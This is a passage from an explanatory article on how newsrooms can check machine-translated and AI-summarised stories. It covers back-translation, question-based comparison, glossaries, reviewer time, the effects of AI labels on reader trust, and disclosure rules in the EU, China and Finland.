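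It helped much less on WMT-21, where Chopra and colleagues say the changes in meaning are subtler. SynCED, the easiest set, includes errors that the researchers' software inserted. A detector that scores well on such errors may therefore catch a missing "not" but overlook a translation that makes a paraphrase sound like a quotation. The training and test examples also came from the same three collections and covered only English-to-German translation. A detector for Hausa would have far fewer examples to learn from.

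### Checks for an editor who reads one of the languages

Suppose an English-speaking editor who can't read Swahili is about to publish the Porto story in that language. Back-translation turns the Swahili into English again. If "will not close" comes back as "will close", the editor knows that at least one of the two translations is wrong.

Back-translation misses an error when the second translation reverses it, as when a model confuses the Hausa words for "strike" and "meeting" both times. Using a different system to translate back makes this less likely. Back-translation also raises false alarms, because a correct Swahili sentence can be translated back into bad English.

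Another method is to have a model write questions about the original, such as "Will the ward close before March?", and answer each one separately from the original and the translation. If the answers differ, the editor knows which sentence to have checked. This works well for numbers, names and negations, but it can't find an error that no question covers. For example, it will miss a lost "may" unless one of the questions is about how certain the report is.

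*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four aids for people who couldn't read a translation but had to decide whether to share it. Back-translations, tables of questions and answers, and a model's explanations all led to better decisions, and the tables helped most. Highlighting the errors didn't help, perhaps because participants couldn't understand the highlighted words. The participants weren't editors on deadline, so the benefit in a newsroom could be smaller.

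### Glossaries and links to the source

A glossary gives the translation system approved translations for particular terms. It can ensure that the "weights" of a model become "quanzhong" in Chinese and not the word for physical weight. But "anquan" can mean either "safety" or "security", so if its entry gives only "safety", the glossary will force that word into articles about security.

A model given a glossary may not use it properly. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports on a contest in translating English scientific texts into Turkish, where models followed expert terminology much less closely than human experts did. A small model trained for the task still beat GPT-5.2 at correcting drafts with a glossary. The main difficulty at WMT26 seems to have been different, since Machine Translate's programme lists its terminology findings under the title "The Hard Part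 is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". News about AI would have both problems, because somebody has to notice a new term before adding it to the glossary.

Subject experts also edit machine translations differently from translators. In Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, both groups corrected machine translations from English into French of research abstracts about language technology. The results differed significantly, particularly in terminology and fluency. On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the experts' versions were about 12% longer than the machine translations, and the translators' versions were 1% longer. The experts were mostly working on their own papers, so they may have added explanations that weren't in the English. A newspaper might welcome such additions in an AI story, but it would need to know that they weren't in the original.

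A summarization tool can link each sentence to the passage that supports it. An editor who follows the links can then quickly find a wrong number or an invented quotation, provided the links are correct, which some in the EBU's study of chatbots were not. Links also don't reveal omissions. The misleading Porto summary never mentions that the ward will stay open until March, yet every sentence in it could link correctly to the article.

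### What a human reviewer can catch

Comparing a translation with its original takes much longer than reading the translation alone. If a bilingual editor needs six minutes for a 600-word story, checking the nearly 3,000 stories that the European broadcasters' exchange collects each day would take 300 hours per language, a full day's work for 40 people. Machine translation saves time partly because publishers skip this comparison or do it quickly.

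Under a tight deadline, some of the Finnish journalists would accept a small risk of error if it affected only a minor part of the story. They also worried less about light news, where an error does little harm and is easy to correct online. This is sensible, but even a short doubtful passage can contain a serious error, since dropping one word can reverse a story's meaning. An editor with only two minutes would do better to compare the quotations, numbers, names and negations with the original than to read the whole translation for style.

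Software can direct a reviewer's attention. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which annotators who saw AI-suggested errors marked 1.6 errors per passage, while those who didn't marked 0.5. Skipping the passages in which the software found no errors also cut the annotation budget by 24%. But some of the extra marks may have been false alarms from the software, and skipping passages is risky because software is so poor at finding omissions.

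A reviewer who can't read the source language is in much the same position as the museum visitors without Spanish. The reviewer can fix clumsy sentences, but doing so may remove the only sign that the translation is wrong. Nurminen and Havumetsä found that the main limit on journalists' use of machine translation was that they couldn't verify translations with their own language skills. One interviewee called machine translation from Somali "practically useless" and used it only to choose which parts of an interview to send to a professional translator.

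The person in the story is sometimes its best reviewer. Finnish journalists have to let interviewees check their quotations, and some machine-translate the finished article into the interviewee's language so they can. The French minister would probably object to "demand" right away, but would see nothing wrong if the software turned it back into "demander".

### What readers learn from a label

Labels on AI-processed news range from a bare mention of AI to Nikkei Asia's statement that nobody reviews its translations. NRK's note that journalists have reviewed a summary is more reassuring, but readers still can't tell how careful the review was.

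An AI label can make people doubt accurate news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had done all the work without supervision. The experiments didn't test labels for translations, which may seem less suspicious.

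If labels lower trust in all stories equally, most of the lost trust falls on accurate ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 translated stories contain a critical error, and a label makes a reader reject one in ten regardless of accuracy. The reader would reject 19 accurate stories for every misleading one. A more useful label would identify the step done by software and the person responsible, for example "Translated from Portuguese by software and compared with the original by an editor", with a link to the original. Readers who know Portuguese could check the translation, and others would know what kind of error to expect.

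### Rules in the European Union, China and Finland

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

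The article doesn't mention translations or summaries, but both are text that an AI system has generated. On that reading, YEP News has to label the translations that nobody has checked. BBC News Polska could probably drop its labels, because a journalist approves every story. The article also doesn't define a sufficient review or require the reviewer to know the source language. An editor who skims only the Polish text might satisfy the exception, unless regulators or courts set a stricter standard. The exception gives publishers who fear that labels reduce readers' trust a reason to review everything, but not necessarily to review it thoroughly.

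China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, put more of the burden on technology companies. Services that generate text, such as chatbots and writing tools, must add a visible label, and AI-generated files must also carry a hidden one in their metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find one, they mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the person who posted it says it is, and as suspected AI-generated when they only detect traces of AI. Text copied from a chatbot loses the metadata, so labeling news articles depends heavily on honest declarations and detection software. The rules have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed.

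Finland's press council, the Council for Mass Media, instead requires journalists to check information "as thoroughly as possible – even if it has been previously published", according to its Journalist's Guidelines as quoted by Nurminen and Havumetsä. This applies to a machine translation as much as to a tip from a source, and a label doesn't excuse an error. The council can reprimand an outlet, which then has to publish the decision, but it can't impose fines. It usually acts on complaints, so it is likely to miss errors that readers don't notice.

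Even if a publisher labeled every translation correctly, neither the EU's disclosure rules nor China's would reveal whether 1% or 20% of them contained a critical error. Measuring the error rate would take a bilingual editor and a random sample. If 1% of the translations had a critical error, the chance of finding none in 300 random stories would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, as long as the editor catches every error. At six minutes a story, the audit would take 30 hours for each language.
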